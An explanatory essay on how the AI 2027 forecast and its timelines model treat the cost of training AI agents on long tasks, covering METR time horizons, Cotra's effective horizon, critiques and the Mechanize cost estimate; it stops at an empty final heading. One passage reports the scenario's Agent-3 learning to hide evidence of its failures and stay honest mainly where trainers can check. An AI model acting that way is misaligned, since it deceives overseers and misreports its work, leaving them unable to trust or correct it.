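# How the AI 2027 forecast treats the cost of training agents on long tasks

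## What AI 2027 forecasts and how its agents are trained on long tasks

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and the end of the decade. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean forecast the supply of computing power, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it trains a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In March 2027, Agent-3 automates the company's coding. The rest of AI research is automated by August, and by December OpenBrain has an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

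AI 2027 calls the March milestone a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) says a company has one when 5% of its computing budget could run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition covers writing and running experiments, but not deciding which ones are worth running.

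The year in the title was easy to misread, so in November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year. Their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later; Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030. Coding automation could arrive decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it, so the forecasts have a long tail that makes the medians later than the most likely year.

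### Why long tasks cost more to train on

A serious software project takes a good engineer weeks or months, so a superhuman coder has to be able to complete projects that long. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, which comes from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In early 2025, the 80% horizon of a leading model was about 15 minutes.

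Companies first train a language model to predict text. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt, from start to graded result, is called an episode. Episodes for long tasks use more compute because the model has to produce more text and take more actions. They also take more time, because each step depends on the one before and so the steps can't run in parallel. The episode may still end in a single pass-or-fail grade, which doesn't show which of several thousand decisions led to the result.

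In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, the AI 2027 team guessed that training consists of perhaps 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Those tasks are quick and easy to grade, and a model becomes very good at whatever it can practise a billion times. It can't practise founding a company that many times. Long video games are hardly more practical. A billion ten-hour games would take over a million years of play, or nearly fourteen months if a million copies played around the clock at human speed.

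A 160-hour task, about a month of work, is 9,600 times as long as a one-minute task. If every task ends in one grade, the month-long task gives 1/9,600 as many grades per hour of work.

Grading a model less often doesn't necessarily reduce its learning in proportion. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tries to estimate the reduction by counting bits of information. A model learning to predict text gets about three bits from each token (a word or piece of a word) for most of its training. A pass/fail episode gives at most one bit in total, and only when the model succeeds about half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens on each. Training at that difficulty would therefore yield less than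 one bit per million tokens, roughly a millionth of the rate in text prediction.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord says. Partial credit raises the limit, and one bit about whether a program works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply by the research group Epoch AI to Ord's related work, adds further reason for caution. It describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as limited and suggests that the efficiency of reinforcement learning has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3.

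### Cotra's effective horizon length

The worry predates AI 2027. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. One of its central quantities was "effective horizon length", the amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a change to the model helps or hurts. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this is a question of what counts as one data point. For a language model, it might be a single word. For a model that plays StarCraft, it might be a ten-minute game, since the winner is only known at the end. It could also be an hour spent on a maths problem before checking the answer at the back of the book or, for evolution, an animal's whole life.

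In simplified form, her estimate for a neural network multiplies three things:

training compute ≈ (compute per second of running the model) × (effective horizon length in seconds) × (number of data points)

Lengthening the horizon from one second to one hour multiplies the computation needed for training by 3,600, if nothing else changes. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the short-, medium- and long-horizon versions that Cotra ran. Her estimates for a network of roughly brain size ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the horizon was the real reason the range was so wide.

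Cotra's effective horizon length describes the training problem, whereas METR's time horizon measures what a finished model can do. Trainers can change the effective horizon. In Cotra's example of making coffee, a trainer could reward only the full cup, or could reward each step in the right direction, such as walking to the kitchen and putting the pot on. Rewarding each step shortens the effective horizon, although the task takes just as long. So a model can learn from a month-long project with fairly little compute if someone can grade the work reliably along the way. Much of the disagreement about AI 2027 is over whether anyone can do that grading.

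Clock time is harder to reduce. Cotra told Filan that a model needing 100 million data points can often process 100,000 at a time, which leaves 1,000 sequential updates. If each update had to wait for a 160-hour episode, the run would last 18 years at human speed. At thirty times human speed, it would last about seven months, provided that the episode included nothing that can't be sped up, such as a slow experiment.

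In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander looked back at Cotra's report and concluded that the horizon had mattered very little. The report had to span about twelve orders of magnitude of compute, and its big mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they did. Effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold.

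That seems right for a forecast centred on the 2050s, but it is less reassuring for one that puts automated coding two years away. Going from 15-minute to 160-hour episodes multiplies the length by 640. If cost rises in proportion to length and the number of episodes stays the same, growth of 10.7-fold a year would take about 2.7 years to cover the increase.

### Kokotajlo's premise

Kokotajlo thought progress could be fast because companies had barely begun training models for long-horizon agency, Lifland recalled in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 conversation with Filan. Lifland uses the term to mean taking many steps towards a goal, noticing and correcting mistakes, breaking a problem down, and switching approach when one isn't working. When the group began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo thought models were already very good at most other things, and that a few more orders of magnitude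 of this training might be enough to teach them these skills.

Lifland presents this as an intuition, and nobody seems to have done a calculation to support it at the time. METR made a similar suggestion in 2025, which the AI Futures Project quoted. METR said that training models to act as agents might explain why time horizons had recently grown faster, and might be a more compute-efficient way to lengthen them than further training on text prediction. It also said that the speed-up could be a one-time gain from easy improvements.

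The value of "a few more orders of magnitude" of compute depends on how well skills transfer from shorter tasks to longer ones. If a model has to practise month-long tasks as often as it practised one-minute tasks, a 10,000-fold increase in compute allows about the same number of attempts as before. If error-correction learned on three-hour tasks mostly carries over, a small number of very long episodes might be enough. Lifland leans towards the view that skills transfer. He told Filan that the same agency skills help across many different tasks and at many points within a single task, but said he has had trouble stating this in a formally sound way.

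### The training recipe, from Agent-1 to Agent-4

Agent-1, which OpenBrain finishes at the start of 2026, has the weakness that Kokotajlo's premise describes. It knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it fails at simple long tasks such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Its users get around this weakness by splitting a day's work into small pieces, so humans do the long-range planning and nobody has to pay to train Agent-1 to do it.

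In January 2027, with Agent-2, OpenBrain starts paying for training on long tasks. It uses three kinds of training, the first of which is synthetic data. Existing models produce many solutions, and the company filters them for quality before training on them, for instance by keeping only those that pass a check. This saves human labour and turns one lucky success into an example that a model can learn from token by token. The method depends on having a check that works. A set of tests can do this for a coding puzzle, but for a month-long project the check may account for most of the expense.

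The second is recordings of people doing long tasks. A footnote in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives figures of about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, or $4 billion a year. That buys 40 million hours, enough for 250,000 recordings of 160 hours each. Recordings avoid the single-grade problem because a model that imitates a person has something to learn from at every step. But 250,000 is far fewer than a billion, and this approach assumes the model can learn efficiently from so few examples.

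The third is near-continuous reinforcement learning on video games, coding challenges and research tasks. OpenBrain updates the model every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. Daily updates suit short episodes, but the company would replace the model several times before a week-long episode could be graded, unless the agents work much faster than humans. AI 2027 doesn't discuss this problem, though by March its Agent-3 runs at about thirty times human speed, which would reduce 160 hours of human work to a little over five hours.

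Agent-3 uses two algorithmic breakthroughs. One lets the model reason for longer by passing vectors of numbers back into itself instead of writing its thoughts out as text. AI 2027 guesses that companies had not adopted this by 2025 because the gain was small compared with the loss of training efficiency, and forecasts that the gain will outweigh the loss by April 2027.

The other breakthrough, iterated distillation and amplification, bears more directly on long tasks. It works as a loop:

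1. Amplification: take the current model and spend far more compute on each problem than usual. Let it think longer, use tools, consult other copies, or try many times and keep the best result.
2. Distillation: train a new model to reach those results quickly and cheaply.
3. Start again from the new model.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned in this way, with search as the amplifier. The loop reduces the compute needed for later episodes, because the model learns to do in one step what used to take a long stretch of reasoning. Amplification itself takes more compute, which AI 2027 says is sometimes orders of magnitude more per answer. The loop also goes wrong if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. Go has a winner and code has tests, but for everything else AI 2027 assumes that by early 2027 models have become good enough at judging things like the quality of a piece of work.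 This is probably the most important assumption in the recipe. A good judge also shortens what Cotra calls the effective horizon, since it can grade half-finished work. The scenario includes a version of this judging going wrong, in which Agent-3 learns to cover up evidence that it has failed and stays honest mainly where its trainers can check.

Once Agent-3 has automated coding, it can also build training environments, the simulated workplaces where agents practise, which saves a good deal of human labour. But each training episode takes more resources. In earlier environments, one agent got some chips and instructions for an experiment. In the new ones, a thousand copies get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a set of research challenges, and are scored on how impressive their results are.

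AI 2027 has one place where slow feedback slows training. OpenBrain keeps its human staff in March 2027 partly because research taste, the sense of which experiments to run, "has proven difficult to train due to longer feedback loops and less data availability". In June, removing the humans would still slow research by 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues apply this limit to choosing research but largely exempt coding, which they describe, when discussing Agent-1, as an easy domain for automatic feedback. The exemption is reasonable for code that comes with tests, but harder to defend for a months-long project whose design flaws show up at the end.

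In September, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. OpenBrain trains it by having what AI 2027 calls giant virtual corporations of copies work on long tasks, mostly in simulation and partly on real AI research, while copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade the work. AI 2027 says the new process needs less data because of algorithms that Agent-3 discovered. By this point AI is reducing the resources needed to train AI, and the argument depends on automated coding having arrived on time.

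### How much compute the recipe gets

In a companion document, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, divides up the leading company's compute as follows.

| Share of the company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AIs that do research | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
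| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |

Monitoring uses the small remainder. Post-training, where the reinforcement learning happens, rises from 40% of the compute for training runs in 2024 to 60% in 2026 and at least 90% throughout 2027. OpenBrain starts no large new text-prediction runs that year. In June, with progress limited by compute, it decides to keep training its existing model. Experiments grow to use more compute than training.

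Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and the table doesn't give the length of the training tasks. His figures still allow a rough test of Kokotajlo's premise. They imply that post-training uses about 4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and about 10^28 in 2026, the last full year before Agent-3. With this 24-fold increase, a bit more than one order of magnitude, the same number of episodes could each run 24 times as long, or six hours instead of 15 minutes. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the rate Alexander cites, two years of progress would extend the six hours to 54, which is more than a working week and about a third of a working month. Reaching a full working month would require spending more of post-training on agency, transfer between short and long tasks, or graders that can judge work before it is finished.

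## How the April 2025 model turned a trend in task length into a date

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, extrapolates the growth in AIs' time horizons to estimate when they will be long enough for a superhuman coder. The growth rate comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published on 19 March 2025, two weeks before AI 2027. The AI 2027 team has since said that they had formed their views, and mostly finished writing, before they saw METR's graph. So the calculation helps to show why they thought 2027 was plausible, but the date didn't originally come from it.

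### METR's trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Sixty-six, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a skilled person between one and thirty seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and the last seven are research engineering problems with a fixed length of eight hours. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as a task's length. They had 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025, try each task about eight times.

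For each model they fitted a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, h was 59 minutes.

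The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. Models from 2024 onwards gave a doubling time of 104 days, but that estimate used only six models. The revised version of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 143 days for 2024 models, so the size of the speed-up was quite uncertain.

A program can score every one of these tasks, which makes them the kind on which reinforcement learning is cheapest. The trend might be slower for work that is harder to grade. Kwa and colleagues checked for this by rating the longer tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", which includes features such as unclear feedback and changing conditions. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly as on the others. This is somewhat reassuring, though no task scored above 8, and the researchers thought that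 writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

### Three curves from the same starting point

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's long-run and recent figures, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about how long the horizon has to be. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was 10 years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month projects in a real company would probably be enough. He required a much longer horizon on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed weren't the best engineers and didn't know the code. On some problems from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to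 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. These lengths are in working time, so a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000.

The other big choice is the shape of the curve. Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, superexponential if each takes less time than the one before, and subexponential if each takes more. In the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last in the superexponential case and 10% more in the subexponential case. Lifland gave the three shapes probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

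If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months

with r at 0.9 or 1.1. When r is exactly 1, the total is just T × n. Going from 15 minutes to 160 hours takes 9.3 doublings, and going to Lifland's 10 work-years, or 20,000 hours, takes 16.3. With T at 4.5 months, and before any other adjustment, the results are:

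| Curve | Months to reach 160 hours | Months to reach 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 28 (July 2027) | 37 (April 2028) |
| Exponential | 42 (September 2028) | 73 (April 2031) |
| Subexponential | 64 (July 2030) | 168 (March 2039) |

The superexponential curve reaches any horizon, however long, within 45 months, because the sum 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … never exceeds 45. On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, so the argument about the required horizon matters much less. Raising the requirement from one month to 10 years adds nine months on the superexponential curve, compared with 31 months on the exponential curve and more than eight years on the subexponential one.

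Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough to run, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than the public ones METR tests. They also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. They measured this with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI help than with humans alone. Lifland expected it to reach 8.5 by the time of a superhuman coder, and Jurkovic 5.5. They applied it only to algorithms, which they counted as half of AI progress, with the other half coming from compute. Even so, the multiplier makes the "exponential" case speed up in calendar time.

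Finally, they ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing most of the inputs from their confidence intervals, to get a range of dates.

### The second method and the May update

Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts with a forecast of when AI will do about as well as the best human could in eight hours on five problems from RE-Bench, METR's research engineering benchmark. It then adds time for each way a superhuman coder's job is harder than the benchmark. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months to get to month-long tasks, three to handle large codebases, and six to work without tests or a detailed description of what to build. Making the AI fast and cheap to run added 6.9 months, and the remaining gaps added about nine. These are months of progress at the 2024 rate, so the gaps take less calendar time when AI helps with the work.

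In May 2025, Lifland revised both methods, after comments from a reader called Peter Johnson. His medians for a superhuman coder moved as follows.

| Method | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

Most of the 18-month change in the first method came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Another five months came from making superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons, instead of fixing at the start of each run whether growth would be superexponential. After the update, only a quarter of runs were superexponential from the beginning.

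### Where training cost enters

Neither method has a parameter for the cost of training on long tasks. METR's trend reflects this cost indirectly, since companies paid for the training that took models from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of an hour. Extending the trend assumes that they can keep paying for this training as tasks lengthen at the same rate.

In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic say that growth might be subexponential if each longer horizon takes large amounts of training on tasks of that length. This is very close to the critics' main objection, but here it is only one possible reason for subexponential growth, which has a 10% probability in the model.

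It is less clear that the extra compute needed for longer tasks would produce a subexponential curve. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the rate Alexander cites, it doubles about every three and a half months. Suppose a company needs the same number of episodes at each new length, and an episode twice as long takes twice as much compute. The company could then double the length every three and a half months, which is faster than the 4.5-month doubling time in the forecast. So compute needs that rise in proportion to length are compatible with exponential growth, as long as the company can put the extra compute into long tasks.

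The curves differ much more later on. The tenth doubling takes the horizon from 128 hours to 256:

- On the exponential curve, it still takes 4.5 months, during which effective compute grows 2.4-fold. The company can double the length of its episodes and run about a fifth more of them.
- On the subexponential curve, it takes 10.6 months and effective compute grows eightfold, enough for four times as many episodes at twice the length.
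- On the superexponential curve, it takes 1.7 months and effective compute grows by only about 40%. The company has to double the length of its episodes while running 30% fewer.

This calculation is rough. It leaves out the time each episode takes, and the growth rate may not apply to reinforcement learning. But it suggests that the superexponential curve already assumes a model needs less and less training at each new task length, because skills transfer from shorter tasks or because graders can judge unfinished work.

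The forecasters at FutureSearch, a company that supplied its own estimates for the second method, were more worried about this. They allowed 11 months for agents to learn to handle large codebases, compared with three for Lifland and Jurkovic, partly because training might need synthetic data, and generating it for projects this complex "could be a huge challenge". They also allowed 18 months for agents to learn to work without outside feedback, while Lifland allowed six and Jurkovic three. Jurkovic thought it plausible that reinforcement learning on easily graded tasks would generalise well to others. FutureSearch's median for this method was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

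The "cost and speed" gap is about running the AI once a company has trained it. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated it from the falling price of a given level of performance. It doesn't account for the cost of training, which could be extremely high even for a model that is very cheap to run.

The forecast does allow for limits on total spending. In its second method, growth in compute halves from 2029 because companies may struggle to keep increasing their spending on training. This slowdown depends on the date, not on the length of the tasks. In runs that use the superexponential curve, task length reaches 10 work-years before 2029, so the slowdown would often come too late to matter.

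### Whether agency training speeds up the trend

METR suggested that training models to act as agents had sped up the trend, perhaps as a one-time effect, which matters for the choice of curve. Kwa and colleagues thought that, on balance, such training was more likely to make growth faster than it had been in 2019–2024. They also expected limits on compute to slow growth somewhat, and better algorithms to offset part of that slowdown.

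Lifland and Jurkovic cite this as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but it is only weak evidence. A new kind of training could raise the growth rate once and leave it constant afterwards, so that growth would be faster but still exponential. If the gain was temporary and the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon would reach 160 hours in August 2030, 65 months after March 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on METR's later results, which showed faster growth, predicts a similar slowdown once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute, presumably because spending on it can then grow only as fast as the total budget.

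### The case for superexponential growth

The main argument is based on general agency skills, which Lifland expects to transfer between tasks. People use the same skills whether a project takes a month or a year. The AI Futures Project therefore expects that going from a one-second horizon to a one-day horizon takes more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, though both multiply the horizon by a similar factor.

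Another argument for faster-than-exponential growth comes from the definition of a time horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. This seems right, but it doesn't help much with dates, because the speed-up could come long after AI has automated coding. Lifland and Jurkovic said it was unclear how much the argument showed about the range they were forecasting.

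In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. One objection was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. If the horizon started at a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes, with the same doubling time, it would still become infinite before the end of 2029. Titotal also fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's data. Both fit about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

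Another of titotal's objections is closer to the question of training cost. Language models depend on huge amounts of data, and there are far more worked examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Longer tasks might therefore be harder for an AI to learn than for a person, even if the general skills are the same.

The AI 2027 forecasters replied in detail late in 2025. They said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon, as in the nanosecond example, should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on what the AI can already do. That answers the objection fairly well, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should be 10% quicker. They admitted that they hadn't spent much time comparing curves and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence. They still thought the argument from general skills was strong enough that they should have given superexponential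 growth more than a 45% chance.

Lifland also said that, judging from his own coding, he would expect the effect to become substantial at task lengths between weeks and months. The original curve has it starting at 15 minutes. If each doubling took 4.5 months until the horizon reached a 40-hour week, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, reaching 160 hours would take about 41 months, almost the same as on the exponential curve. Reaching ten work-years would take about 60 months, compared with 37 on the original curve. One can therefore accept the argument from general skills and still get a date about two years later.

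Other researchers disagree about whether successive doublings of task length get easier. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood Research sees a plausible case for slightly superexponential growth over the following two years, and expects it to matter more after that. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty for AIs barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may have come from models passing through this range. Outside it, each doubling added roughly the same difficulty, which gives no sign that doublings get easier at the other lengths METR has tested.

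### The coding error

Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI research in 2022 ran at about 0.6 times its speed without AI help. This was because the code mistakenly interpolated the progress multiplier, when Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to interpolate the speed-up, which is the multiplier minus one. With a multiplier that starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The simulated AIs therefore helped with research too much, too early. Fixing the mistake made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

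Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted and a few of the authors' own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

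## The dispute with Epoch and Mechanize researchers over training cost

Kokotajlo gave a figure for long-task training well before AI 2027. In November 2023, while working at OpenAI, he debated Cotra and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, in a written dialogue called *AI Timelines*. His median estimate was that AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs in four years. Cotra's median was 13 years and Erdil's was 40.

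### How much long-task training is enough

Kokotajlo thought the necessary training would take a few orders of magnitude less compute than Cotra did, because he had become sceptical of comparisons with the human brain and because he expected a lot of training on short tasks and a little on long ones to work, perhaps after a few years of tinkering. His guess was 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, with a "cherry on top" of 100 million or fewer tasks lasting a million seconds each. A million seconds is 278 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work.

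If predicting the next moment counts as one second of experience, the short examples and the long tasks each add up to 10^14 seconds, so adding the long tasks only doubles the total. If all 100 trillion examples had to last a million seconds, the total would be 500,000 times larger than Kokotajlo's. The saving depends on skills carrying over from short tasks to long ones. It also still requires 100 million long tasks, far more than the 250,000 that the recordings OpenBrain buys in AI 2027 would cover.

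Cotra had come to agree with much of this. In 2020, she expected long-horizon training mainly because a model might need it to become good at learning very new things. By 2023, she thought AI could speed up AI research without that ability, because a company could train it on exactly the work it wanted done. She compared the result to a grizzly bear, which has an instinct for catching salmon. People evolved to hunt on the savannah and can still run companies, but she was inclined to doubt that AI would transfer skills that far within the next decade. She expected companies to need bigger models and more engineering to make up for this, which is partly why her median was later than Kokotajlo's.

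Training cost matters more if she is right than if Kokotajlo is. If a model learns only what it practises, and the job consists of month-long projects, the company may have to pay for it to practise on projects of that length.

Erdil gave a 50% chance that compute-based forecasting models captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure they did, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra's dates. In his median scenario, companies would be training AI models with 10^28 to 10^30 operations within five to ten years, but those models might still lose track of their reasoning over long chains of thought or fail to debug complex code. Kokotajlo replied that these weaknesses would shrink rapidly over the next few years, and that AI could speed up research considerably in the meantime. Erdil said he would move substantially towards Kokotajlo's view if a model trained on some kinds of video game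 could learn an unfamiliar kind in about an hour.

About a year later, Cotra said her timelines had become much shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. Kokotajlo and Erdil also tested their disagreement by predicting when AI could replace the engineers Kokotajlo would need to run his own machine-learning experiments. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15.

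### Erdil's case for slower progress

By April 2025, Erdil's median estimate for when all remote work would be automated was about 20 years away. He published his reasons in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), three weeks after AI 2027 came out. Most of the essay is about things other than training cost, though it is sometimes grouped with the objection about training cost.

Erdil started with the limits of extrapolation. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, so he used revenue as a proxy, assuming that full automation would be worth about $20 trillion a year. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, would reach that revenue in seven or eight years if its exponential growth continued. Erdil expected the growth rate to fall by about 30% at each doubling, so each doubling of revenue would take about 43% longer than the last, whereas in AI 2027's superexponential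 case each doubling of task length takes 10% less time.

The slowdown had not reached the leading AI companies by the end of 2025. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% that year and Anthropic's by around 800%. Lifland apparently thinks extrapolating revenue misses the main disagreement, but neither he nor Kokotajlo seems to have written a full reply to Erdil's essay.

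Erdil also doubted there would be a software-only singularity, in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates sharply without much more hardware. He thought a researcher's job was much messier than writing code, and that research would run short of compute for experiments. He gave about a 10% chance that, sometime in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled. He admitted that his arguments here were "not very strong". This disagreement affects what happens after AI 2027's superhuman coder arrives more than when it arrives.

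Erdil's argument about cost concerns running AI agents. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but he estimated that they are less than ten times faster at work like that of OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. He expected AI to need at least as much compute as human brains use before it could do all remote work.

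A slower agent also takes longer to train, because each training episode consists of running the agent. Erdil didn't draw out this consequence. At ten times human speed, 1,000 updates on 160-hour tasks would take 22 months, compared with seven months at Agent-3's speed.

### Missing agency, and Barnett's faster view

Erdil explained his worry about agency most clearly in a March 2025 Epoch AI podcast, where he and his Epoch colleague Matthew Barnett compared their forecasts. By agency he meant the ability to carry out a plan sensibly and change it when circumstances change. He saw rapid progress in maths and programming but no comparable trend in agency. Anthropic's Claude had taken about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had learned from many walkthroughs and could probably have told a human player what to do.

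Some of Erdil's examples were very short tasks. In one, a model sees ten files, one of which contains a password worth $3, and opening a file costs $1. Finding the password takes about five attempts on average, so the best choice is to open none. Models usually started opening files anyway. If models fail as agents on a task this short, paying for longer episodes may not fix the problem. Erdil expected companies to solve it by finding a new training method and scaling it up, as they had with reasoning models.

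He came closest to the objection about training cost when he said that a lack of cheap real-world data might hold back progress on many tasks. Evolution had billions of years of real-world feedback, while AI companies have tight limits on time and money.

Barnett expected faster progress than most people at Epoch. He thought economic growth would exceed 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil thought this would take about 35 years. Barnett thought the most important limitation of models was that they couldn't maintain a coherent picture of what they were doing over a long period, and that companies might solve this within a few years. He also pointed out that AI had mastered game-playing, language and then mathematical reasoning in about a decade, and that perhaps only three or four such areas remained.

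Erdil replied that those three areas had taken about nine orders of magnitude more compute, and that growth at that pace couldn't continue beyond the end of the decade. Barnett called this "a very good point". But nine orders of magnitude across three areas averages about three each, close to the "few more orders of magnitude" that Kokotajlo thought would be enough for agency. On these figures, much of the disagreement is over whether agency comes next. Erdil guessed that another ability would come next, such as handling long contexts or combining text with images.

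### Mechanize's estimate

In 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who had also worked at Epoch, founded Mechanize, which builds training environments and sells them to AI companies. That August, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argued that AI companies should spend more on each task. Mechanize benefits if they do, and the post ends with an advertisement for engineers to build environments.

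Their estimate of the compute that a company spends on one task is a simple product:

cost per task = tokens per episode × price per token × episodes per training run × number of runs

The researchers said an episode on a leading company's tasks already used about 100,000 tokens. They expected 500,000 a year later, because Epoch had found that models' outputs were getting five times longer each year. They priced these tokens at $15 per million, the rate xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model, because a company that uses its chips for training can't also use them to sell output. One episode then costs $7.50. With 64 attempts at each task, the number DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used for its R1 model, the cost rises to $480. Using the task in five training runs brings it to $2,400.

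The model makes 64 attempts at a task because the usual algorithm, as SemiAnalysis' *RL systems mind the gap* explains, compares each attempt with the average of its group and reinforces the better ones. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score. If it succeeds at a hard task 1% of the time, all 64 attempts will fail in about 53% of groups, and with pass-or-fail grading the $480 spent on each of those groups is wasted. Long tasks at the edge of a model's ability are especially likely to have this problem, unless the grader can give partial credit.

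Erdil and colleagues concluded that it would be wasteful to spend $2,400 on compute for a task that cost only $100 to make. They expected companies to pay a few thousand dollars for each task and to employ experts who might spend months acquiring the necessary knowledge. They thought that within a few years the tasks might include running a mock online shop or debugging a large software system under realistic load.

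So the essay assumes companies will pay for expensive episodes, and doesn't treat their cost as a barrier to training. The expert labour may be a bigger problem for AI 2027's dates, because companies can't increase it as quickly as they can buy chips. AI 2027 avoids much of this problem by having Agent-3 build environments, but only after Agent-3 has automated coding. It isn't clear whether Kokotajlo or Lifland has responded directly to Mechanize's estimate.

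### Greenblatt's lower figure

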